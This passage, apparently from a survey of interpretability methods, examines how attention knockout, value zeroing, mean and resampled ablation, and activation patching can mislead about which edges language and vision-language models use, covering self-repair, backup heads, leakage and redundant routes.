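|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the edge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value in this prompt | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Value in the other prompt | −4 | 4 | 0 |
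| Average value of the other keys | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Normal output | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Output after a block | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Output after value zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output after replacement | −2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Blocking changes the output in all three cases, so a drop does not distinguish them. Replacement changes the output only when the edge carries something that differs between the prompts. Value zeroing seems to separate the sink from the other two only because this sink's value is exactly zero. Real sinks have short but nonzero value vectors, and later layers may depend on them, as in the robot model of Zheng and colleagues.

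The result also depends on the choice of the other prompt. If a researcher replaces a value from "Beats Music is owned by" with one from "YouTube is owned by", the test detects only information that differs between the two companies. An edge that carries the relation "owned by" would look like an enabling condition, because both prompts share that relation. To test for the relation, the researcher needs a prompt that asks something else about Beats Music, such as where it is based.

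How the answer changes also matters. If the model answers "Google", the edge almost certainly carried information about the company. If "Apple" only becomes less likely, the new value may just have clashed with the rest of the prompt.

### Gentler ways to remove what an edge carries

Replacing a value with one from another prompt is one of several alternatives to blocking, and each has its own weakness.

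- Mean ablation uses the average value over many prompts. It keeps whatever is the same in all of them, so it should leave an enabling condition intact. But the average may itself be an abnormal state. In the small network of Grant and colleagues, the average of the two class A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network would put it in class B.
- Resampled ablation uses the value from a randomly chosen prompt. That value is normal by itself, but it may contradict the rest of the prompt and mislead the model.
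- Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's method of using the least damaging constant. Any damage that remains is harder to blame on a bad choice of constant, but the researcher has to search for a new constant for each component or edge.

The choice of ablation rule can determine which parts of a model seem important. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) cites several studies in which the circuit recovered from the same model changed with the ablation rule, the measure or the data. The paper replaces a removed edge's contribution with its contribution on a matched prompt that has a different answer, on the grounds that the effect of zeroing can mean either "this edge mattered" or "this input is unfamiliar". The paper's edges link components such as heads and feed-forward networks, not positions in the text, but the same objection applies to zeroing a value vector.

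A simple way to improve blocking is to leave the attention sink unblocked. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". To disable attention in a layer, they let the last position attend only to itself and to the sink, which is the first token, a start token without content. In six models, these two tokens already received 64 to 80 per cent of the last position's attention on average. In a head with these shares, blocking would multiply the remaining weights by only 1.3 to 1.6. Much of the freed weight would go to the sink, so the head would behave roughly as it does when no token is relevant to it.

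Zhou and colleagues applied this block to one window of neighbouring layers at a time in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and changed little when it was in later layers. They kept attention weights in all other layers at their normal values, so the block could not affect accuracy by changing attention elsewhere.

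These results support Endy and colleagues' argument about drops confined to certain layers better than a single peak would, because the same kind of block hurt performance in one place and improved it in another. The improvement was also too large to be noise. Blocking from a chosen layer to the end of the model raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent and Mistral's from 45.2 to 65.9. Each test compared one right answer with one wrong one, so damage that only made the choice more random would have moved accuracy towards 50 per cent. The researchers report results for the best starting layer in each model, which exaggerates the gain somewhat, but probably by less than 17 points.

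Two other methods also pointed to the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues first replaced the attention outputs at the last position with those from a prompt without the negation. The model's preference again changed most when they did this in the middle layers. They then checked which words the attention outputs made more likely, such as "solid" when the prompt said "not gas". For more than 80 per cent of the prompts, a language model found words that fitted the negated phrase in at least one of nine layers, most often layer 14. Blocking edges and replacing outputs have different side effects, and reading off the words changes nothing in the model, so general damage is unlikely to explain all three results.

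The block can show that the last position needs something from the rest of the prompt around layer 14. Because it closes all but two positions at once, it can't show whether the last position reads this from "not", "amphibian" or a word in between.

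## What does a small drop show when information can take another route?

Blocking an edge can leave the answer almost unchanged even if the edge carried information used to produce it. The same information may also reach the query position from another key, through another head, or by way of another token. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the loss. Most measurements of these effects come from removing whole heads or layers, so we can only partly infer how large the effects are for single edges.

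### Two keys with the same value

Suppose a head gives three keys weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If only the first key is blocked, renormalisation raises the second key's weight to 1 and the output is still 1. Blocking only the second key also leaves the output at 1. Blocking both lowers it to 0. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and call this compensation attention self-repair.

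Value zeroing would detect both edges in this head, because setting either value to zero halves the output. Knockout detects neither, although Geva and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the two methods have effectively the same blocking effect.

Edin and colleagues prove that gradients have the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the score of key $j$, $\alpha_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the rate at which the answer's logit $z$ rises as the head puts more weight on that key. Then

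$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one key's score takes weight away from the others. If the others support the answer equally well, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero and raising the score doesn't help. The proposition covers the realistic case in which a few other keys keep a little weight. If all keys whose weight is above a small threshold support the answer equally, the gradient for each of their scores shrinks with the threshold.

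For example, let the weights be 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before, and treat the head's output as the logit. The gradient of the output with respect to the first key's weight is 1, but the gradient with respect to its score is only 0.005. Blocking this key alone lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.98, while blocking the first two keys together lowers it to 0.

To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues examined the 1 per cent of attention weights that mattered most for the output. They kept the cases where at least two keys had weights above 0.01, and counted a case as self-repair if $g$ was nearly the same for all those keys (a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean). Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They chose the thresholds only to get cases they could count and plot, and the count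 is not a share of all attention. But the search covered the most influential weights, which are the ones researchers would most want a knockout study to detect.

They then removed the two largest scores in each of these cases, first separately and then together. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

Knockout studies usually block a group of positions at once, which closes some of the alternative routes. If "Beats" and "Music" hold the same content, blocking both stops one from replacing the other. But the content can still get through "owned" if that position has also picked it up.

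### When other heads take over

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 are the best-studied case of one head replacing another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the damage from removing the main name movers these backups offset. In its prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution to it, from 0.57 to 1.68.

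Removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28. When Gong and colleagues also kept the backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The 0.28 drop therefore greatly understates how much the name movers contribute in a normal run.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts and replaced one attention layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than usual, which they called the Hydra effect.

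McGrath and colleagues compared how much each layer adds directly to the answer's logit with how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also depend on the missing output. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small effect that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may be more robust to removal.

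### Losses that shrink without a second route

Part of that 70 per cent came from late feed-forward networks, not from attention layers taking over. In the normal run, some of these networks lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an earlier layer supports that token less. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from this change.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar effect to single attention heads in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just occurred. A head in layer 10 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Removing the heads that copy the word leaves the layer 10 head with nothing to suppress.

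In the task with Mary and John, McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and added up the changes in the later heads' contributions. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. These heads attend more to a name when the name movers have copied it, and lower its logit. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, and raise its logit. Removing the name movers therefore makes the suppressing heads lower the name's logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

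Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This drop accurately measures the first head's net contribution in the normal run. Now suppose that no head subtracts anything, but a backup head adds 0.7 when the first head is removed. The logit again falls by 0.3, but this understates the first head's contribution, because the full 1 reached the output in the normal run. Since both cases produce the same drop, we can't tell them apart from the drop alone.

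Normalisation can also reduce the loss. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger. If the right token's logit was $\ell$ and the head had added $d$ to it, the change is

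$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

With $\ell = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) derived this formula in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and estimated that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. The figure is rough, since they looked only at the 2 per cent of tokens where each head contributed most, and capped the percentages between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were often extreme. They also loosely describe it as a share of all self-repair.

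The estimate may not apply to blocked edges. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they set the head's output to zero, normalisation amplified the remaining logits on all the selected tokens, but when they replaced it with the head's output on other text, this happened on only 91 per cent of them. A head with a blocked edge still outputs an average of real values, so blocking probably affects the length of the residual stream less consistently than zeroing does.

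### How partial and how noisy

McGrath and colleagues had studied factual prompts and whole layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads while the models read ordinary training text, and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit a little. This is less of a problem for researchers who only want to know which components matter, because a few matter far more than the rest, and shrinking all effects somewhat would rarely change which ones stand out. But if self-repair hides much more of the effect for some components than for others, borderline ones may be misclassified.

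For the same head, self-repair also ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where the model did better without the head. For some heads, the size of the direct contribution did not predict the loss at all. We therefore can't correct a measured drop by multiplying it by a standard factor.

Averages can hide this variation. If blocking an edge lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the others, the average drop is only 0.08. This small average doesn't show that the edge is unimportant, because the model needs it on some prompts.

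### Larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these forms of repair in the Mary and John task. They zeroed the outputs of heads that retrieve the right name, and measured repair by comparing the logit these heads had contributed with the fall in the margin between the two names. In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model from the factual-recall experiments, removing the top ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and feed-forward networks contributed 0.51 of this, weaker suppression 0.32 and normalisation 0.14.

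They then removed a contribution of roughly 0.8 logits from each of six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. They repeated the test with selected backup heads held at their normal outputs, and then with both these and the suppressing heads held at their normal outputs. A negative number in the table means the margin grew.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Drop in the margin | Drop with backup heads kept normal | Drop with backup and suppressing heads kept normal |
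|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing these heads made the answer slightly better, even though they had supplied about 0.8 logits of support. From the drop alone, the heads would seem useless or mildly harmful. In the three largest models, 54 to 68 per cent of the lost support showed up as a drop at the output.

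One reason is that the larger models suppress the right name less in a normal run. Suppression takes away about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release. Its backup heads still help, since the drop grows by 0.30 when they can't respond.

The last two columns don't measure repair exactly, because keeping a head at its normal output while everything around it has changed also affects later computation. In the three largest models, preventing both responses made the drop larger than the contribution that Gupta and colleagues had removed.

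The trend suggests that a small drop is less likely to be misleading in a larger model, but the evidence comes from one task with templated sentences. McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters, and it still made up for about 70 per cent of the loss on factual prompts, though they replaced whole layers rather than selected heads. We therefore can't judge from a model's size alone how much to trust a small drop.

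Some compensation in newer models also seems to work differently than in GPT-2. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring additions is about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi do not show this pattern.

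Patrawala and colleagues also changed how much of one layer's addition the next layer could read. When they doubled it, the next layer's addition opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's addition could point in the same direction as the missing one and partly replace it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that removing a whole addition puts the model in an unnatural state and may set off a separate form of self-repair. They measured the direction of vectors, not the effect on the answer, so we don't know how much of a drop this response would hide.

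### Leakage through other positions

Backup heads and normalisation can reduce the drop after any kind of removal. When an edge is blocked, the drop can also be small because the content stays intact at the key position, from which other edges can still carry it.

When a three-layer model with one head per layer reads the tokens "Music", "owned" and "by", information from "Music" can reach "by" directly in any layer. It can also go to "owned" in one layer and from there to "by" in a later one.

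```
Music ----------------> by     in layer 1, 2 or 3
Music ---> owned -----> by     in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3
```

That makes six routes. The table shows which of them remain open after different blocks.

| Block | Routes that remain |
|---|---|
| "by" cannot read "Music" in layer 2 | Direct in layers 1 and 3, and all three through "owned" |
| "by" cannot read "Music" in layers 2 and 3 | Direct in layer 1, and all three through "owned" |
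| "by" cannot read "Music" in any layer | All three through "owned" |
| "by" cannot read "Music" or "owned" in any layer | None |
| Neither "by" nor "owned" can read "Music" in any layer | None |

The last two blocks both stop the leak but have different side effects. The first also removes whatever "owned" contributes by itself, such as the fact that the question is about ownership. The second lets "by" attend to "owned" but changes the vector at "owned", which can no longer receive information from "Music".

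The windows that Geva and colleagues use against leakage only partly prevent it. The second row of the table shows one. It blocks direct routes in neighbouring layers, but "by" may have attended to "Music" before the window starts, and in a deeper model it could also do so after the window ends. However wide the window is, the routes through "owned" stay open unless the researcher blocks those edges too.

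In a 48-layer model with these three tokens, information could pass directly in 48 layers and through "owned" in 1,128 pairs of layers. A nine-layer window on the direct edge blocks only nine of these 1,176 routes. Most of the others may carry nothing useful, so the count does not measure how much information still gets through.

Geva and colleagues reply that they mainly wanted to find critical edges, and that an edge they find critical is still critical even if leakage occurs. This is a good reply for large drops, because if the answer gets much worse while all the other routes are open, those routes were not enough to preserve it under this block. Leakage would usually make the drop smaller, so the edge may matter even more than the drop suggests. But the reply holds only if the drop comes from missing information and not from general damage.

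A small drop does not show that the model makes little use of the blocked edges, because the same information may take another route. A list of edges that cause large drops may therefore leave out edges that the model uses just as much but can replace. Comparisons between drops have the same problem. If blocking the subject's edges causes a larger drop than blocking the relation's, the subject's edges may carry more information, or the relation's information may get around the block more easily because its words are closer to the end of the prompt and have already passed their content on to other tokens.

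The argument that factual recall happens in stages depends on a kind of leakage, in which information about the relation reaches the last position before the late layers. The evidence is that blocking attention from the last position to the relation tokens in late layers causes only a small drop. But the drop would also be small if the last position normally read the relation in those layers and could get it from another token when blocked.

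### Two soldiers and two edges

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. Edin and colleagues use an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would be fatal. The prisoner survives only if both soldiers are stopped, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

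In a hypothetical knockout experiment, two edges, A and B, both carry the answer to the last position.

| Edges blocked | Probability of the right answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| A | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the effects were independent and additive, blocking both would lower the probability by 0.05. The difference between the actual joint drop and this sum is the interaction:

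$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B = 0.80 - 0.02 - 0.03 = 0.75$$

Here $d$ is the drop caused by blocking the given edges. A large positive interaction suggests that the edges can replace each other. The interaction is negative if the edges are consecutive steps on one route, because blocking either one already breaks the route. For example, if blocking A, blocking B and blocking both each lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the interaction is 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.60.

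The choice of measure can create an interaction even when there is no redundancy. Suppose the answer starts at a probability of 0.99 and each block independently lowers its log-odds by 3. One block then lowers the probability to 0.83, and both lower it to 0.20. The interaction is about 0.48 in probability but zero in log-odds. In the invented example above, the interaction is strongly positive on both scales (3.9 in log-odds), so the nonlinearity of the probability scale cannot explain it.

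Renormalisation may also cause a large joint drop, because blocking two keys of one head can raise the remaining weights far more than blocking either alone. To test for this, a researcher can block A together with an irrelevant edge that has as much weight as B. If blocking that pair does little harm, the drop from blocking A and B is more likely to come from losing the content they share.

### Why nobody tests every combination

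Blocking edges in pairs is not enough if three edges each carry the answer, because the model can still get it from the third. In general, if $n$ edges are each sufficient, only blocking all $n$ shows that the model needs at least one of them.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven, the number of name movers and backup heads combined. There are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets of any size. Even a five-token prompt has 2,160 attention edges, more than the number of heads, and testing every pair of edges would take 2.3 million runs for that prompt alone.

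Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from heads they already suspect. They measure the effect of removing each of the remaining heads twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the suspected heads, and rank these candidates by how much their effect grows. This takes about two runs per candidate instead of one per combination of heads. The growth includes all the interactions between the candidate and the suspected heads, but the method doesn't separate one interaction from another.

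When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67 per cent. They also removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage. Backup heads then ranked above other heads only 40 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, so the high score depends on removing the name movers in particular and not just on disturbing the model.

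They also prove that a backup which is completely inactive in the normal run can look identical to an irrelevant head if researchers only measure heads one at a time in the intact model, so refining single knockouts would not find it. But their own method needs a starting set, which is hard to choose when each single knockout causes only a small drop. The evidence for the method is also weaker outside this task. Across twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven.

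Edin and colleagues instead change the softmax gradient so that it approximates the effect of changing several scores together. Their method needs no starting set, but it relies on an assumption they call naive, that every change affects all the interacting scores.

### What a small drop rules out

In the invented example, the drop of 0.02 shows that the model can do the task without edge A while edge B is open, at least on those prompts and by that measure. It doesn't show that edge A carries nothing or that the model doesn't use it, since edge A may deliver the answer every time the model runs normally.

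A small drop is stronger evidence that the model can do without the blocked information when the block closes more routes. If "by" cannot attend to "Music" in one layer and the model still predicts "Apple", there are many possible explanations, including that information from "Music" reached "by" through another route. If no later position can attend to "Music" in any layer and the model still predicts "Apple", that explanation is ruled out, because information can only leave the "Music" position through attention. The model can therefore answer this prompt without "Music", but it may still use the word when it is available and rely on "Beats" alone only when it is not.

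## Does blocking reveal the route a model normally uses?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a good test of whether an edge that a model needs when other edges are blocked is also one it normally uses. An image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred vectors, which occupy positions in the token sequence before the question. Image content can then travel in two ways to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

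```
Direct route:   image ----------------------> last position
Text route:     image ------> question -----> last position
```

On the direct route, the last position attends to the image tokens. On the text route, the question's tokens attend to the image, and the last position attends to the question. In late 2024 two groups used attention knockout to find out which route models take and reached different conclusions.

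### Two knockout studies

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA 1.5 7B, which represents each picture as 576 tokens. They chose 100 pictures, asked questions such as "What is on the bed?", and started the model's reply with "It is a". They blocked attention from the last position to the tokens covering the object and those directly around them. The model kept 82 per cent of its correct answers when the block was in layers 15 to 24, and 67 per cent when it was in all layers. A block in the first ten layers made no difference. Neo and colleagues concluded that the last position extracts the object's identity directly from the image tokens in the middle to late layers.

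Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of what happens. When they replaced the same image tokens with an average vector, so that no position could get the object's identity from them, the model lost 87 per cent of its correct answers to these questions. It lost 33 per cent when they blocked only the last position's access to those tokens. The object's identity therefore probably reached the answer through other positions for roughly half of the questions. Neo and colleagues tested one such indirect route, in which the last row of image tokens collects a summary of the picture. Blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image had no effect. They did not block the question from attending to the image.

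Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) did block those edges in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs, blocking the edges in windows of nine layers. The figures below are for the 40-layer model.

- Blocking the question from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60 per cent on average in the first five layers. Around layer 10 there was another drop, of about 21 per cent in four of the six question types.
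- Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent, mainly in the middle layers.
- Blocking the last position from attending to the image made almost no difference. There was a slight effect on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

Zhang and colleagues concluded that image content moves into the question's tokens in two stages and then to the last position. The early drop of 60 per cent calls for some caution because it came mostly from blocking image patches that do not contain the objects in the question. These patches are usually numerous, so blocking them may shift a lot of attention weight and do general damage. The drop around layer 10 came mostly from blocking patches that do contain those objects, so it is better evidence that the question's tokens collect relevant content.

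The studies differ in their tasks as well as in the edges they blocked. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object, while many of Zhang and colleagues' questions require comparing objects or relating them to each other. Three of their six question types also list the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" In two of these three types, the last position depended mainly on the listed options and much less on the rest of the question. If a question already contains the word "wood", the model can collect the evidence for that answer at that word, but a question like "What is on the bed?" doesn't contain any of its possible answers.

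Blocking both routes at once cannot show which one the model normally uses. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on LLaVA models in which no token after the image could attend to the object's tokens. Performance fell when the block was in early to middle layers and hardly changed when it was in later ones. This suggests that information about the object leaves the image tokens in the early to middle layers, but it doesn't show which positions receive it.

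### Descriptions and videos

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked the 76-billion-parameter model InternVL2 to describe 80 photographs. They used another language model to compare the objects mentioned in each description with those mentioned when nothing was blocked. The score runs from 0 to 1, but the comparison is imprecise, so even blocks with hardly any effect score only about 0.8.

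When the words of the description could not attend to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4. The model still named the main objects, such as a cat in a sink, but left out details such as the toothpaste beside it. When the words of the prompt could not attend to the image, the score was 0, even though the words of the description still could.

Kaduri and colleagues infer that the prompt's tokens hold a summary of the image. The score of 0.4 supports this, since information about the main objects must have reached the description through those tokens. The score of 0 is harder to interpret, because instead of describing anything, the model wrote that it could not view images or repeated "I'm sorry". If the prompt's tokens have received no information from the image, their vectors may resemble those of a prompt sent without one. The model might then need the blocked edges to attempt a description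 at all.

*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) found that the route in video models depends on how the question is asked. With multiple-choice questions, content moved from the video to the question and its options, and then to the last position. When the model instead had to complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the", without options, the last position also took in content directly from the video. In longer replies, the verbs the model had already written became a further source, and blocking the direct route had less effect.

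Kim and colleagues also kept each kind of edge only in the layers where blocking it had reduced performance, and blocked the last position from attending to the video in every layer. This left 42 per cent of the edges in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a video benchmark fell from 51.5 to 51.2 per cent, whereas blocking the same number of edges at random lowered it to 40.1 per cent. The remaining edges are therefore enough for the task, but the model may still use the direct route from the video to the last position when it isn't blocked.

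### Giving the image and the question different answers

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used both knockouts and counterfactual patching on three tasks:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- Relations: "Where is the star in relation to the circle?"
- Localisation: "Where is the star in the image?"

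Each task had 400 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and a set of more natural images, mostly photographs. The main results are for Qwen3-VL-4B, and the answers are single words.

Suppose one picture shows a circle and another a square. Salazar and colleagues first run the model on the square with the recognition question and save the vectors at the question's tokens. They then run it on the circle with the same question, but replace the question's vectors with the saved ones at every layer. If the model answers "circle", the answer followed the image tokens, and if it answers "square", it followed the text. For relations and localisation in natural images, the second picture was a mirror image of the first, which swaps left and right. The researchers used only pairs for which the model normally answers correctly on both pictures.

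The table compares the patching results with the knockouts, which covered all layers. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and images | Answers that followed the patched text (%) | Last position cannot read image | Question cannot read image | Last position cannot read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
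| Relations, synthetic | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, natural | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

According to the patching results, the model recognises objects by the direct route and judges relations by the text route. For localisation, it uses the direct route with synthetic pictures and mostly the text route with natural ones. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may first have to find the right object among the others in a photograph, but they did not test this.

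Patching one layer at a time showed the same pattern. For relations, the answer depended first on the image tokens, then on the question's tokens in the middle layers, and finally on the last position. For recognition, replacing the question's vectors had no effect at any layer.

The prompt could change the route too. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible shapes in the recognition prompt, patching the question's tokens began to change the answer, even though accuracy on the synthetic pictures was 100 per cent either way. Listing the options did not change the main route for the other two tasks, and neither did rewording the questions. The effect of listing the shapes fits the other studies, since Zhang and colleagues often listed the options and Neo and colleagues did not.

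The pattern was similar in Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA 1.5 7B differed mainly in using the text route for localisation even in synthetic pictures.

### When the model falls back on the other route

In the recognition task, the answer followed the image tokens in every synthetic pair. But accuracy did not fall when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the image. Judging from the knockout alone, the direct route would seem to play no part.

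To test whether the text could supply the answer instead, the researchers replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question's vectors from a normal run with the original picture. The model then recognised the shape in all 400 synthetic cases and the object in 81.9 per cent of the natural ones. The question's tokens therefore contain the object's identity even when the model normally takes its answer from the image tokens.

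Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model switches to the text route when the direct one is blocked, so ablations can show "what models could do rather than what they normally do". The text route almost completely replaced the direct one here, whereas backup heads in text models usually make up for only part of a loss. Blocking the last position's attention leaves the vectors of the question's tokens unchanged, so the switch requires no new computation at those tokens.

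Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, came closer to testing this directly by blocking both routes. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B about the colours of objects in photographs. Blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy only slightly when the question's tokens could still attend to it. When the question's tokens could not attend to it either, the same block lowered accuracy from the first token of the answer. This is what we would expect if either route can replace the other.

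The model may have been damaged even where the table shows a zero. Salazar and colleagues counted an answer as right if it ranked above the other permitted answers, even if all of them had become unlikely. In the noise experiment on synthetic localisation, the model's first choice was "center", which was not a permitted answer, in 399 of 400 cases. The correct position still ranked first among the four permitted answers, so accuracy was 100 per cent.

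The knockouts also missed part of the text route. For relations, more than 90 per cent of the answers followed the text, but blocking the last position from attending to the question caused a drop of at most 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues left the special tokens that mark the turns of the conversation unblocked, so these tokens may have passed the content on. The direct route may also have taken over, and they leave the explanation open.

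Blocking the question from attending to the image matched the patching results best, since it lowered accuracy by more than 10 points only where answers followed the text. But the size of the drop did not reliably show how often the model uses the route. In synthetic relations, 98 per cent of answers followed the text, yet this block lowered accuracy only from 100 to 89.5 per cent. Accuracy without the image was 25 per cent, so when this route was blocked, the model still got the image information for most answers by some other route.

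In LLaVA 1.5, even blocking the question's attention to the image seems misleading about the route the model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues describe the model's patching results as similar to Qwen's except for localisation, which would mean that it recognises synthetic shapes by the direct route. Yet blocking that route lowered its accuracy on shapes by half a point, while blocking the question's attention to the image lowered it from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no image. From these knockouts alone, one would conclude that LLaVA recognises shapes by the text route.

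They do not explain this conflict. The question's tokens may need to attend to the image for some reason other than passing on information about the shape, as may have happened when InternVL2 produced an apology instead of a description of the picture. This possibility matters for the original dispute because Neo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both studied LLaVA models.

### Which knockout results survive

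Neo and colleagues' claim that the last position reads objects directly from the image is well supported, mainly by the patching. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same kind of questions, again starting the reply with "It is a", and the answer followed the image in 59 of 61 pairs. Blocking the direct route in that model slightly raised accuracy. If Neo and colleagues had run a similar knockout on Qwen instead of LLaVA, they would probably have rejected a route the model uses.

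Neo and colleagues' claim that the model does not rely on a summary in the last row of image tokens has weaker support. Performance did not drop after the blocking, but the last position could still attend to the object's own tokens, so the result shows only that the model can do without such a summary.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence supports the text route for questions about relations and for recognition questions that list the options. It does not show that the direct route contributes almost nothing in a normal run. They found only a small drop when they blocked that route, but Salazar and colleagues also found a small drop when they blocked a route that the model was using.

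Kaduri and colleagues' score of 0.4 remains good evidence that the prompt's tokens hold enough information to name the main objects, but it doesn't show that the model normally gets those objects from the prompt. The missing details are better evidence about the direct route, because the model left out the toothpaste even though the text route was open. The text route evidently could not supply it. Renormalisation could explain some of the loss, but Kaduri and colleagues also found that words for an object tend to attend to its place in the image.

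The claim that the selected edges are sufficient still holds for the video models, because it concerns what the models can do. The claim that the route depends on the form of the question is also more credible now that patching has shown a similar change in image models.

### How far to trust the patching results

Patching can also miss a source the model normally uses, because it makes two sources disagree and records only which one the answer follows. Suppose the image tokens add 7 to the logit of "circle" relative to "square", and the question's tokens add 3. The normal margin is 10. If the researchers patch the question's tokens so that they favour "square" by 3, the margin falls to 4 and the model still answers "circle". If every pair were like this, patching the question's tokens would never change the answer, even though they normally supply 30 per cent of the margin.

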